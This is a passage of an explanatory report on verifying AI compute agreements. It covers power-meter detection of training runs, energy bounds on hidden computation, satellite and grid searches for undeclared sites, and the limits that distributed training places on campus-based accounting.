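| Whistleblowers and interviews | All four kinds | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness | Whatever the staff know |

The measures in the table are weakest on workloads. The first three are available now, but none of them shows what the chips are computing. The technical measures that do are unfinished, and they handle the material that AI companies guard most closely. A network tap, for example, copies the data passing between chips and checks it against the declared job. Baker and colleagues think that both sides would have to vet such devices thoroughly, and that the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware around the chips. Until much more research is done, they expect that states could get around both these devices and security features built into the chips.

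Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful about one design, in which a secure processor beside each AI chip compares the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. At Abilene, that could mean fitting processors to as many as 400,000 chips. They also point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so a government that wanted an agreement soon could get one by letting inspectors in, accepting a loss of secrecy rather than a delay.

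In the meantime, employees may be the best source of information about a campus's tenants. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use, but say their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. One engineer can start a different job on a cluster in a few minutes, but handing over more than 220,000 chips to a rival company, as SpaceX did, takes lawyers, accountants, network engineers and support staff at both firms. Any of them could tell an inspector who the new tenant was.

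## How much can a meter at the boundary say about the computing inside?

A verifier can't tell from a monthly energy total whether a campus was training a model or using one to answer questions. Readings taken several times a second might be enough, because large training runs make a campus's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Two 2026 papers by the same three researchers test what a verifier could learn from power readings. One finds that a modest meter detects nearly all training that an operator runs openly, but the other finds that power readings alone put almost no limit on how much computing an operator could hide.

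### The rhythm of training

The chips in a large training run draw close to full power while computing each step and much less while exchanging the results. *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a power supply that smooths these swings, gives the example of a load drawing 35 megawatts during computation and 7 during communication. The swing is often smaller. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, use a drop of about 30 percent in their model of training power. The cycle in their model repeats about once a second, and computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of it.

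The swings are visible from outside because the chips vary their power in step. Suppose each of 10,000 servers varies its power by 1 kilowatt. If they all vary together, the total varies by 10 megawatts. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel, and the variation in the total grows only with the square root of the number of servers, to about 100 kilowatts.

When servers handle user requests, their power draw fluctuates without a steady frequency. Requests arrive at random, and the software adds them to the batch and removes them at every step, so the work in each step keeps changing. Separate groups of servers also don't need to wait for each other. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Patel, Choukse and colleagues that reflect this difference between inference and training. Training had such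 large simultaneous peaks that it left only about 3 percent of headroom below the power limit, compared with about 21 percent for inference.

Utilities have seen the rhythm of AI training in grid measurements. In *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026) studied a 100-megawatt AI training load on Dominion's system, using grid sensors that report 30 times a second. Two months of data show an oscillation at 0.4 hertz, or one cycle every two and a half seconds, with a second component at 0.8 hertz. Both disappeared one day in July. The load's pattern changes every few days, and Mishra and colleagues attribute this to changes in how the operator schedules and configures its training. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), Dominion at first mistook a 0.4-hertz oscillation for a stability problem on the grid.

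### Finding the beat

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm in the readings of a single power meter. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. No step can finish until the slowest chip does, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A test for one fixed frequency soon stops matching the rhythm.

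Their solution comes from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, where researchers also have to follow faint, wandering tones. The method cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame, it measures how far every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz stands out from the typical level. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

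score = (total prominence along the path − total change in frequency) ÷ number of frames

Prominence is the logarithm of a frequency's power relative to the typical level in its frame, and the method counts changes in frequency in steps of one sixteenth of a hertz. A strong beat that drifts slowly gets a high score. Inference has peaks too, but they jump between frequencies, so a path that follows them loses points for every jump. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

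The tests used the simulated power draw of a data center with one dominant job, either a training run or inference. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of inference recordings would raise a false alarm, the method detected every openly conducted training run when the beat's frequency drifted by up to 0.4 hertz. Detection fell to 96 percent at 1.5 hertz, the largest drift tested. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98 percent of runs with a steady beat but only 23 percent when the beat drifted by 0.4 hertz.

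A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is still too high for a verifier to act on one recording. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a campus that only served users would set off about three alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combine the scores over a whole day. In 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run, the combined test raised three false alarms. An operator who tries to hide a run can lower the chance of detection, but doing so slows the computing or makes the training less efficient.

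### Would it work on a real campus?

These detection rates come from synthetic data. The training half of the simulation has some support because Ko and Zhu took its main parameters from published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues had to write the inference half themselves and haven't checked it against recorded power. The lack of a check matters mostly for false alarms, since real inference could be more regular than their model.

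The Dominion record eases one doubt by showing that the beat of at least one real training load reaches the grid. At 0.4 hertz, it is slower than the beat of any main training run in the simulation, but still within the detector's search range. Other jobs may be slower still. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose power swings repeated anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. The slowest of these would fall outside the search range. A verifier could extend the range to lower frequencies but would need longer frames.

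The detector also responds to any regular schedule, whether or not the chips are training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with a similar cycle, including a repetitive program unrelated to AI. Even classifiers more elaborate than the path score labeled at least 97 percent of each load's recordings as training. Honest operators could be misclassified in the same way when they use a finished model to process documents in bulk, because that work can have a cycle too.

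Electrical equipment also produces periodic signals. Mishra and colleagues also show a data center record that doesn't come from an AI training load, in which regular dips in voltage produced a spectral line at every whole number of hertz, including 1 hertz, the center of the detector's range. A power meter might show less of this pattern than the voltage record did. Still, the verifier would need a list of the known lines at each campus, like the lists gravitational-wave researchers keep for their instruments.

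An alarm is informative only at a campus that isn't supposed to be training models. OpenAI trains models openly at Abilene, so an alarm there would give the verifier no new information. The method is also meant for runs that dominate a campus. Both versions of the simulated data center included eight small training and fine-tuning jobs, each using 1.25 percent of peak power, and they count as normal background under the threshold. At Abilene, 1.25 percent of capacity is nearly 13,000 H100-equivalents.

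The main simulation's weakest assumption is that the equipment between the chips and the meter lets every power swing through unchanged. Grid companies are trying to get rid of these swings. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, the utility Southern Company limits a large load's swings between 0.1 and 5 hertz to 10 megawatts at the grid connection. If Abilene's eight buildings were drawing their full 1,176 megawatts and their power dropped by 30 percent in every cycle, the swing would be about 350 megawatts. A campus of that size on Southern Company's system would have to remove roughly 97 percent of that swing.

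Operators can already smooth out the power pulses that training produces. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing meant to protect the grid and the site's own equipment completely removed these pulses from a large cluster's power draw. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power path that suppressed frequencies near that of the pulses, removing half of the signal made almost no difference, but removing 90 percent or more near 1 hertz cut detection to between 45 and 63 percent. They suggest placing a second meter on the chips' side of any batteries that smooth the load. This wouldn't help if the smoothing happened on the chips themselves, as it did in the large cluster. So metering at the boundary might work well at one campus and fail at another that smoothed its load only to comply with its utility's rules.

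### Many amounts of computing fit one energy total

The other paper, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asks how much computing took place, whatever its purpose. It starts from an energy balance for a chip that may be doing undeclared work:

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

Here E is the metered energy, C₁ is the number of declared operations, and C₂ is the number of hidden ones. r₁ and r₂ are the average energy per operation for each kind, and E₀ is the overhead energy the chip uses even when it isn't computing. The verifier knows E from the meter and C₁ from the declaration, and wants to find C₂. But it can't measure r₁, r₂ or E₀ separately, so it has one equation with four unknowns.

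The energy per operation varies a lot because switching transistors uses energy, and some operations switch many more than others. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, it changed by a factor of 13.5 between 8-bit and 32-bit numbers, and by a factor of 1.9 depending on the numbers' values. The chip's voltage should also change it by a factor of roughly 1.5, though Kimpson and colleagues took that figure from physics and did not measure it.

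Even with the number format fixed at 16 bits, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule. A chip that used 2.19 million joules beyond its overhead could therefore have performed anywhere from 10^18 to almost 2 × 10^18 operations. A perfect meter would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is in how much energy the chip uses per operation.

Kimpson and colleagues turn this into an upper bound by letting every unknown take the value that is worst for the verifier:

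most hidden operations = (range of r₁ × C₁ + range of E₀) ÷ lowest r₂

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. As an operator declares more work, the uncertainty about its energy grows, but less time remains for hidden work. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, and the meter can't exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do if it ran declared work all the time. The figure exceeds 1 because the bound measures capacity in 16-bit operations, and the A100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations in the remaining 58 percent of the time.

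This worst case may never occur, because it combines several extremes that might not be possible at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also measured pairs of runs that used the same energy. In each pair, one run was honest and the other included undeclared work, which was as much as 0.41 times capacity. The true worst case for an A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 times capacity.

More information lowers the bound considerably. In this table, each row adds to what the verifier knew in the row above:

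| What the verifier knows | Hidden work it can't exclude (× declared capacity) |
| --- | --- |
| Total energy, and that the declared work used the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model code in the tests | 0.071 |
| That the chip was in use throughout, never cold and idle | 0.059 |

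The second row is the hardest to achieve, because a power meter can't measure a chip's clock speed and no other method of measuring it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1. The last two rows are assumptions about the operator, which the verifier would have to justify in some other way. All four rows also assume that the declared work took place.

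### What 0.059 would mean at Abilene

At Abilene, 5.9 percent of capacity is about 60,000 H100-equivalents, or 30 times what a meter error of 0.2 percent could hide. Hidden work on this scale would reach the draft treaty's limit for a training run, 10^24 operations at 16-bit precision, in less than five hours. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because this bound is a share of capacity and doesn't average out over time as random meter errors do, so the amount of work that could be hidden grows with every hour.

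The scaling is very rough. The measurements come from single A100s, while Abilene has much newer chips that may use energy differently. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from a counter inside the chip, whereas a meter at the campus boundary would also record cooling and electrical losses. Variation in those would widen the range of E₀, which already accounts for about 70 percent of the 0.059. They also offer no version of the bound for many chips behind one meter, and the result could depend on how the operator divides the declared work among them. The 60,000 figure suggests only that even a very well-informed verifier would have a gap of tens of thousands of chips, if the A100 results carry over.

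If an operator's declared work uses the full capacity of every chip, the upper bound on undeclared work is zero. Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting relies on the same reasoning. Energy readings can support this kind of accounting but can't replace it.

### Different questions, different meters

The two papers are compatible because the timing of power use and the total provide different information. A regular beat suggests that chips are training together but doesn't show how many. A 100-megawatt swing could come from a 333-megawatt run whose power drops by 30 percent in each cycle, or from a 125-megawatt run whose power drops by 80 percent. The energy total sets only a loose limit on the number of operations and doesn't show their purpose. A verifier that detected a beat at a campus declared as inference-only would have good reason to send inspectors, who would have to find out how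 large the run was.

They also need different meters. A utility's billing meter typically records energy every 15 or 60 minutes, which is enough for the energy bound because the bound uses only the total. A billing meter can't detect the beat, because even a 15-minute reading averages about 900 cycles into one number. The detector needs at least two readings a second, or 172,800 a day, compared with 96 a day for 15-minute billing. Each reading must be averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cancels out a one-second cycle, and in the simulations it cut detection to 32 percent.

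Grid operators already have some faster instruments. The telemetry in their control rooms reads power about once a second, which is just too slow. At that rate, the simulated detector found only 33 percent of runs. Sensors like Dominion's, which take 30 or 60 readings a second, are more than fast enough. A verifier might therefore be able to use equipment some utilities already have, if the operator and the utility agreed to share the data. They might hesitate, because a competitor could also use such a record to see when a training run started, stopped or changed.

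Once-a-second telemetry could still help with a different problem, finding campuses that work on the same training run. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, look for slower swings, lasting 10 to 30 seconds, that occur at several substations together. They calculate how much of the variation the sites have in common. For three sites with equally large swings and the same correlation ρ between each pair:

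index = (1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3

The index is one third for unrelated sites and 1 for perfectly synchronised ones. In a simulated grid with three AI data centers, it separated shared episodes from normal operation far better than chance. But it may miss runs that use a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, because such methods don't require the campuses to stay synchronised.

Sensors closer to the chips do much better than any meter at the boundary. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200, a newer relative of the H100, and took about 200,000 readings a second. The monitoring software was trained only on the declared work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training in the test, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The recordings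 are real, unlike the simulated ones for the boundary meter, but they cover a single chip running a small model. The method also requires a complete and honest recording of the declared work for comparison. With one probe per chip, Abilene would need about 400,000 probes, all inside the servers, where the operator would least want a foreign inspector's equipment.

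## Which agreements could rest on campus accounts, and how much would they miss?

A verifier can check a promise to switch a campus off just by confirming that no power reaches the chips, but to check a promise to keep training runs small, it has to know what the chips computed. The table lists five possible commitments, starting with the easiest to check at the boundary.

| Commitment | What boundary evidence can prove | What it leaves open | Unit to add |
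| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed shutdown | No power is reaching the chips | Whether the chips are still there | Sealed halls, with a chip register |
| Freeze on new large sites | No new campus is going up | New chips in existing buildings | Buildings and chips |
| Cap on each site's capacity | Peak power is below a limit | How much computing each megawatt supports | Chips |
| Limits on a named company | Total power of the campuses it uses | The company's share of each | Tenants, added up over all sites |
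| Limit on the size of training runs | A maximum number of operations | What the chips computed, and with which other campuses | Jobs and linked clusters |

### From a shutdown to a rule on use

A shutdown is the easiest case because, when the power is zero, errors in the figures used to convert megawatts to computing, such as overhead and chip type, don't matter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and treats complete shutdown as the last resort that stays reliable when other monitoring leaves doubt. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses it in the same way. If the verifier can't be sure enough what some chips are doing, the operator has to turn them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off.

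The reading has to be zero on every feed, including on-site turbines and batteries. But a closed campus still needs some power for lighting, security and pumps. If Abilene drew one megawatt for these, less than 0.1 percent of its capacity, that power could instead run about 870 H100-equivalents, which would complete a prohibited run of 10^24 operations in about two weeks. Inspectors would therefore want to disconnect the data halls and seal them. Seals would also show whether anyone had removed chips, which a power record can't show. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities.

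A partial shutdown is much harder to confirm. If Oracle promised to switch off half the chips at Abilene and did so, the load should fall by about half, but it would also fall if all the chips stayed on with less work to do.

Verifying a freeze on new sites depends more on images and permits than on meters. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a US bill for such a freeze. The relevant section heading in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from Sanders's office, mentions only construction, but the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* covers "construction or upgrading". Construction is easy to see, although a verifier would also have to watch existing buildings, since both of xAI's Memphis campuses began in existing buildings. But upgrading Colossus 1 with new servers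 could raise its computing capacity by about half on the same power supply, so a freeze meant to stop computing capacity from growing would need a register of chips.

Boundary meters can directly check a cap on each site's power, but the parties would probably want to cap computing. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path* would prohibit computing above 10^19 operations per second, and *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit it above 10^20. At 16-bit precision, those limits equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, and Abilene exceeds them by factors of about 100 and 10. Reaching the higher limit takes about 80 megawatts of IT power with Abilene's hardware and about 210 with Huawei's at Horinger, so no single cap in megawatts would match that limit for both types of hardware.

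To check a limit on a named company, a verifier would have to add up that company's compute across campuses. This is easier for owners than for tenants. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a verifier could cover most of it by dealing with five companies. But an account organised by owner would credit the Abilene campus to Oracle, although OpenAI uses the chips. The verifier would also need each tenant's share, which nested accounts for each building provide only where a tenant has the building to itself.

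A limit on training runs is the hardest to check, because it restricts how chips are used. A power account gives the maximum number of operations that a campus's energy allowed, which shows compliance only if that maximum is below the limit. The highest limit in the eight proposals is 10^27 operations. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s, drawing 32 megawatts, could perform that many in two years. Abilene could do it in less than 12 days at half its peak speed. A power account could therefore show that small sites had complied, but it couldn't rule out a violation at any large campus.

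Campus accounts work even less well for lower limits. The draft treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of models that existed before the agreement, and Abilene could reach it in less than two minutes. Such training merits its own limit because, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out, a small amount of reasoning training made OpenAI's o1 model far better at difficult science and mathematics questions, while the same computation spent on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. So the training that matters most may barely change a campus's monthly energy total.

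Scher and colleagues expect that checking what chips are used for would require inspectors, cameras or devices on the chips. They compare readings taken from outside a data center with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving a former missile plant but couldn't go inside. They write that the equivalent at a data center would give "some clues". The power-based detector for training would provide one such clue. MIRI's *Summary*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduction to Scher and Thiergart's work, suggests giving verifiers temporary access to sample workloads to learn which patterns of power and network traffic go with harmless work. It also warns that indirect methods like this are hard to make reliable against someone trying to cheat.

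### How much compute is outside the known campuses?

A verifier can only keep accounts for sites it knows about. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The estimate compares the database's capacity with the total implied by chip sales. That interval implies that 21 to 70 percent of the world's capacity was at sites the database doesn't include.

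Part of this gap is deliberate. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly covers the United States and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It can also easily miss sites under 100 megawatts, because they attract less publicity. Each of these small sites adds little, but Epoch AI warns that together they could hold significant computing capacity.

Coverage has grown quickly with effort. The database began with 13 sites in November 2025 and had 86 by September 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44 percent. It now has 99 sites, but the last 13 raised coverage by only about two percentage points, though the world's total was also growing.

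A government could do much better than this on its own territory. It can demand sales records, read electricity meters and require operators to report. The US EIA told senators in a letter that its pilot surveys of data centers would also cover on-site generation. Even without legal powers, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is two and a half times as many as Abilene has, though nothing suggests they are all in one place.

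A foreign verifier might do worse than Epoch AI, which relies heavily on American permits and company statements. Such records are much harder to get in China. Most of the operators in Epoch AI's database also had no reason to hide. The 46 percent is a fair measure of what a research group can find in public sources under those conditions, but a verifier with state powers could find more or less.

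### Where satellites stop being reliable

Satellite images could fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size has cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building, while a site a tenth as large has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from a single analysis, in which an automated classifier recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. This shows that outsiders can detect sites of that size, but not that smaller ones are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a verifier could fully rule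 out that a determined state was hiding a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

The main difficulty with sites between 10 and 100 megawatts is therefore that someone has to look for them, since the images would show them. The list isn't impossibly long. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, though there must be more by now. The same estimate put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

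### Looking for small sites in grid data

Below 10 megawatts, electricity records may be more useful than images. Parshall asks whether American grid data could reveal undeclared groups of 16 to 2,048 chips. The study covers completeness, meaning whether all chips have been declared, and leaves how declared chips are used to other methods.

A 16-chip site draws 26 kilowatts, which isn't enough to identify it. Using a federal survey, Parshall estimates that 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. But if the site had its own meter, its steady load would make it stand out. Most businesses close at night and have an average load of about half their peak, while chips can run at nearly constant power around the clock. In a sample of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six were nearly that steady.

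If the chips share a meter with a larger business, the grid data can only narrow down where to look, and inspectors would have to visit a random sample. Suppose there are N candidate sites, k of them contain chips for the same training run, and inspectors visit n:

chance of missing all of them ≈ (1 − n/N)^k

Parshall counts about 235,000 candidates for 16-chip groups. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 such groups for two years. Inspectors who made about 5,300 visits in that time, or fewer than 3,000 a year, would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The same calculation for other sizes of run gives:

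| Operations in the run | Inspections a year | Under assumptions less favorable to inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^27 | 267 | 804 |
| 10^26 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^25 | 24,112 | 39,966 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. The largest runs are the easiest to catch because they need the most sites, and finding any one site is enough. A single 16-chip site could complete a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in two years. By the same formula, inspectors would need about 112,000 visits a year for a 95 percent chance of finding that site, so random inspections could not enforce the limit.

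Whether 95 percent is enough depends on the cheater. In Parshall's model, cheating pays whenever

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Even with a 95 percent chance of being caught, a government would be tempted to cheat if it valued the finished model at more than 19 times the penalty. Some governments might well value superintelligence that highly.

Utilities have used a similar method to find electricity theft. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility used about 9,000 devices to compare the energy entering parts of its network with the energy recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. A verifier would calculate the same balance, but for a campus instead of a neighborhood.

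Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the national grid data and that they always find the chips when they visit the right site. The first assumption is reasonable for a government policing its own companies, but a foreign verifier would rely on records controlled by the state it was checking. The study also excludes off-grid power, so its results don't apply to sites with their own generators.

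### Training spread over many small sites

Small sites matter largely because developers could combine them for a large training run. MIRI's summary points out that monitoring only large data centers gives cheaters a reason to spread their training over smaller ones. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates training with methods like DiLoCo across sites that each stay below the draft treaty's registration threshold. In the simulation, such networks could exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, as well as the levels at which duties begin under the EU's AI Act (10^25) and California's SB 53 (10^26).

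They would do so inefficiently. Rahman estimates the useful part of the computation by multiplying by two factors:

useful operations = operations performed × network efficiency × model-size factor

Network efficiency falls as more sites take part, mainly because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. The model-size factor accounts for the limited memory at small sites. They must train a smaller model than is ideal for the amount of computation, and much of the extra training is wasted. In Rahman's largest example, a network performs the equivalent of 10^26 operations at a single site, but the resulting model is only as good as one from a well-planned run of about 2 × 10^25 operations. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations also raises hardware costs more than a hundredfold.

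All of this extrapolates a long way from real experiments. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, less than half the draft treaty's limit. Rahman took the main efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and applied them to networks with up to 250 times as many. Rahman considers the general result robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 operations.

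Rahman favors remedies other than campus accounts: a register of chips, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, inspections, and limits on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters. MIRI, where Rahman works, has already added the memory limit to its draft treaty. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that this change nearly doubles a cheater's costs and requires five times as many sites, and concludes that such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret. MIRI is defending its own proposal, but Parshall's inspection figures, which are partly based on Rahman's simulator, also suggest that large networks would be hard to hide.

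### Will large campuses matter more or less?

One can read this evidence as a reason to concentrate on campuses, since the largest runs still depend on them. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, write that until recently the most advanced training had to take place at a single site. Spreading it out is now possible but expensive, and developers are also in a hurry. A very long run isn't worth starting, because a competitor who starts later with better chips, better software and more money will finish first. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

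longest run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

At current rates, the answer is about four and a half months. To perform 10^27 operations in that time, a developer would need about 107,000 H100s and 170 megawatts, compared with 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts over two years. Satellites can detect sites much smaller than 170 megawatts.

The two-year figure comes from the same formula, using the slower growth that Rahman expects under an agreement like the draft treaty. An agreement that slowed AI progress would therefore make long runs at small sites more worthwhile, so cheaters would have less need for large campuses.

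On the opposite reading, campuses will matter less because a given capability needs less computation every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical decline of a factor of three per year. If a model needed all of Abilene's million H100-equivalents today, an equally capable one would need about 12,000 in four years. Chips also perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year, according to Scher and Thiergart, so the power required falls faster, by a factor of almost five per year. At that rate, a capability that needed all of Abilene's 1,176 megawatts today would need about 11 megawatts in three years, which is close to the limit of reliable satellite detection.

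Those trends may not continue, and the draft treaty would restrict algorithm and chip research partly to slow them. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling up, outsiders could lose the ability to detect the most advanced training runs within a decade. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the computation needed for a violation falls. Tracking new chips from the factory should hold up better, because it doesn't depend on the size of the building they end up in.

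The right reading depends on what the parties want to prevent. If they want to stop the most advanced developers from going further, campuses will remain the right places to watch as long as the largest training runs keep growing. If they want to stop everyone from reaching a particular capability, they would have about three years from when it first required a gigawatt campus, if the trends hold. After that, a site near the limit of satellite detection would be enough.
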